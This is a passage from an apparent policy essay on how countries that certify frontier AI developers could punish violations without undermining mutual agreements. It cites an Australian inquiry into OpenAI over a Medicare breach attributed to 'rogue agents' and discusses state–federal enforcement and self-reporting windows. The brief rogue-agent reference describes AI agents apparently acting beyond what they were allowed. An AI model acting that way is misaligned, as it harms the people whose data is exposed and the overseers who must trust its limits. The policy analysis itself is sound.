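Other countries may be more willing to act. Australia's prime minister complained directly to Sam Altman about the Medicare breach, and his government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). But OpenAI is an American company, so Australian ministers could criticize it without casting doubt on their own government's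 word. Even so, the tabled documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials in A would have much more to lose from an early announcement if it contradicted a certificate A had just signed.

In the United States, states share the power to punish developers. An attorney general in Illinois or California does not sign international certificates, and might bring a case that Washington would rather avoid. But California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, which could include some of the military work that B would worry about most. OpenAI's proposals would also have Congress override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal system was ready, neither the state nor the federal system would work for a time. In a country where the same leaders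 controlled the prosecutors and signed the certificate, a developer would have even less reason to fear a case that would embarrass those leaders.

A would be freer to punish its developers if B had promised a milder response to violations that A reported itself. For example, the two could agree that a correction made within 15 days of learning of a mistake would not by itself be a reason to end the agreement. A could then fine a developer for hiding a breach without putting B's restraint at risk. B would have to judge whether the correction was honest, which would be easier if A included the developer's records.
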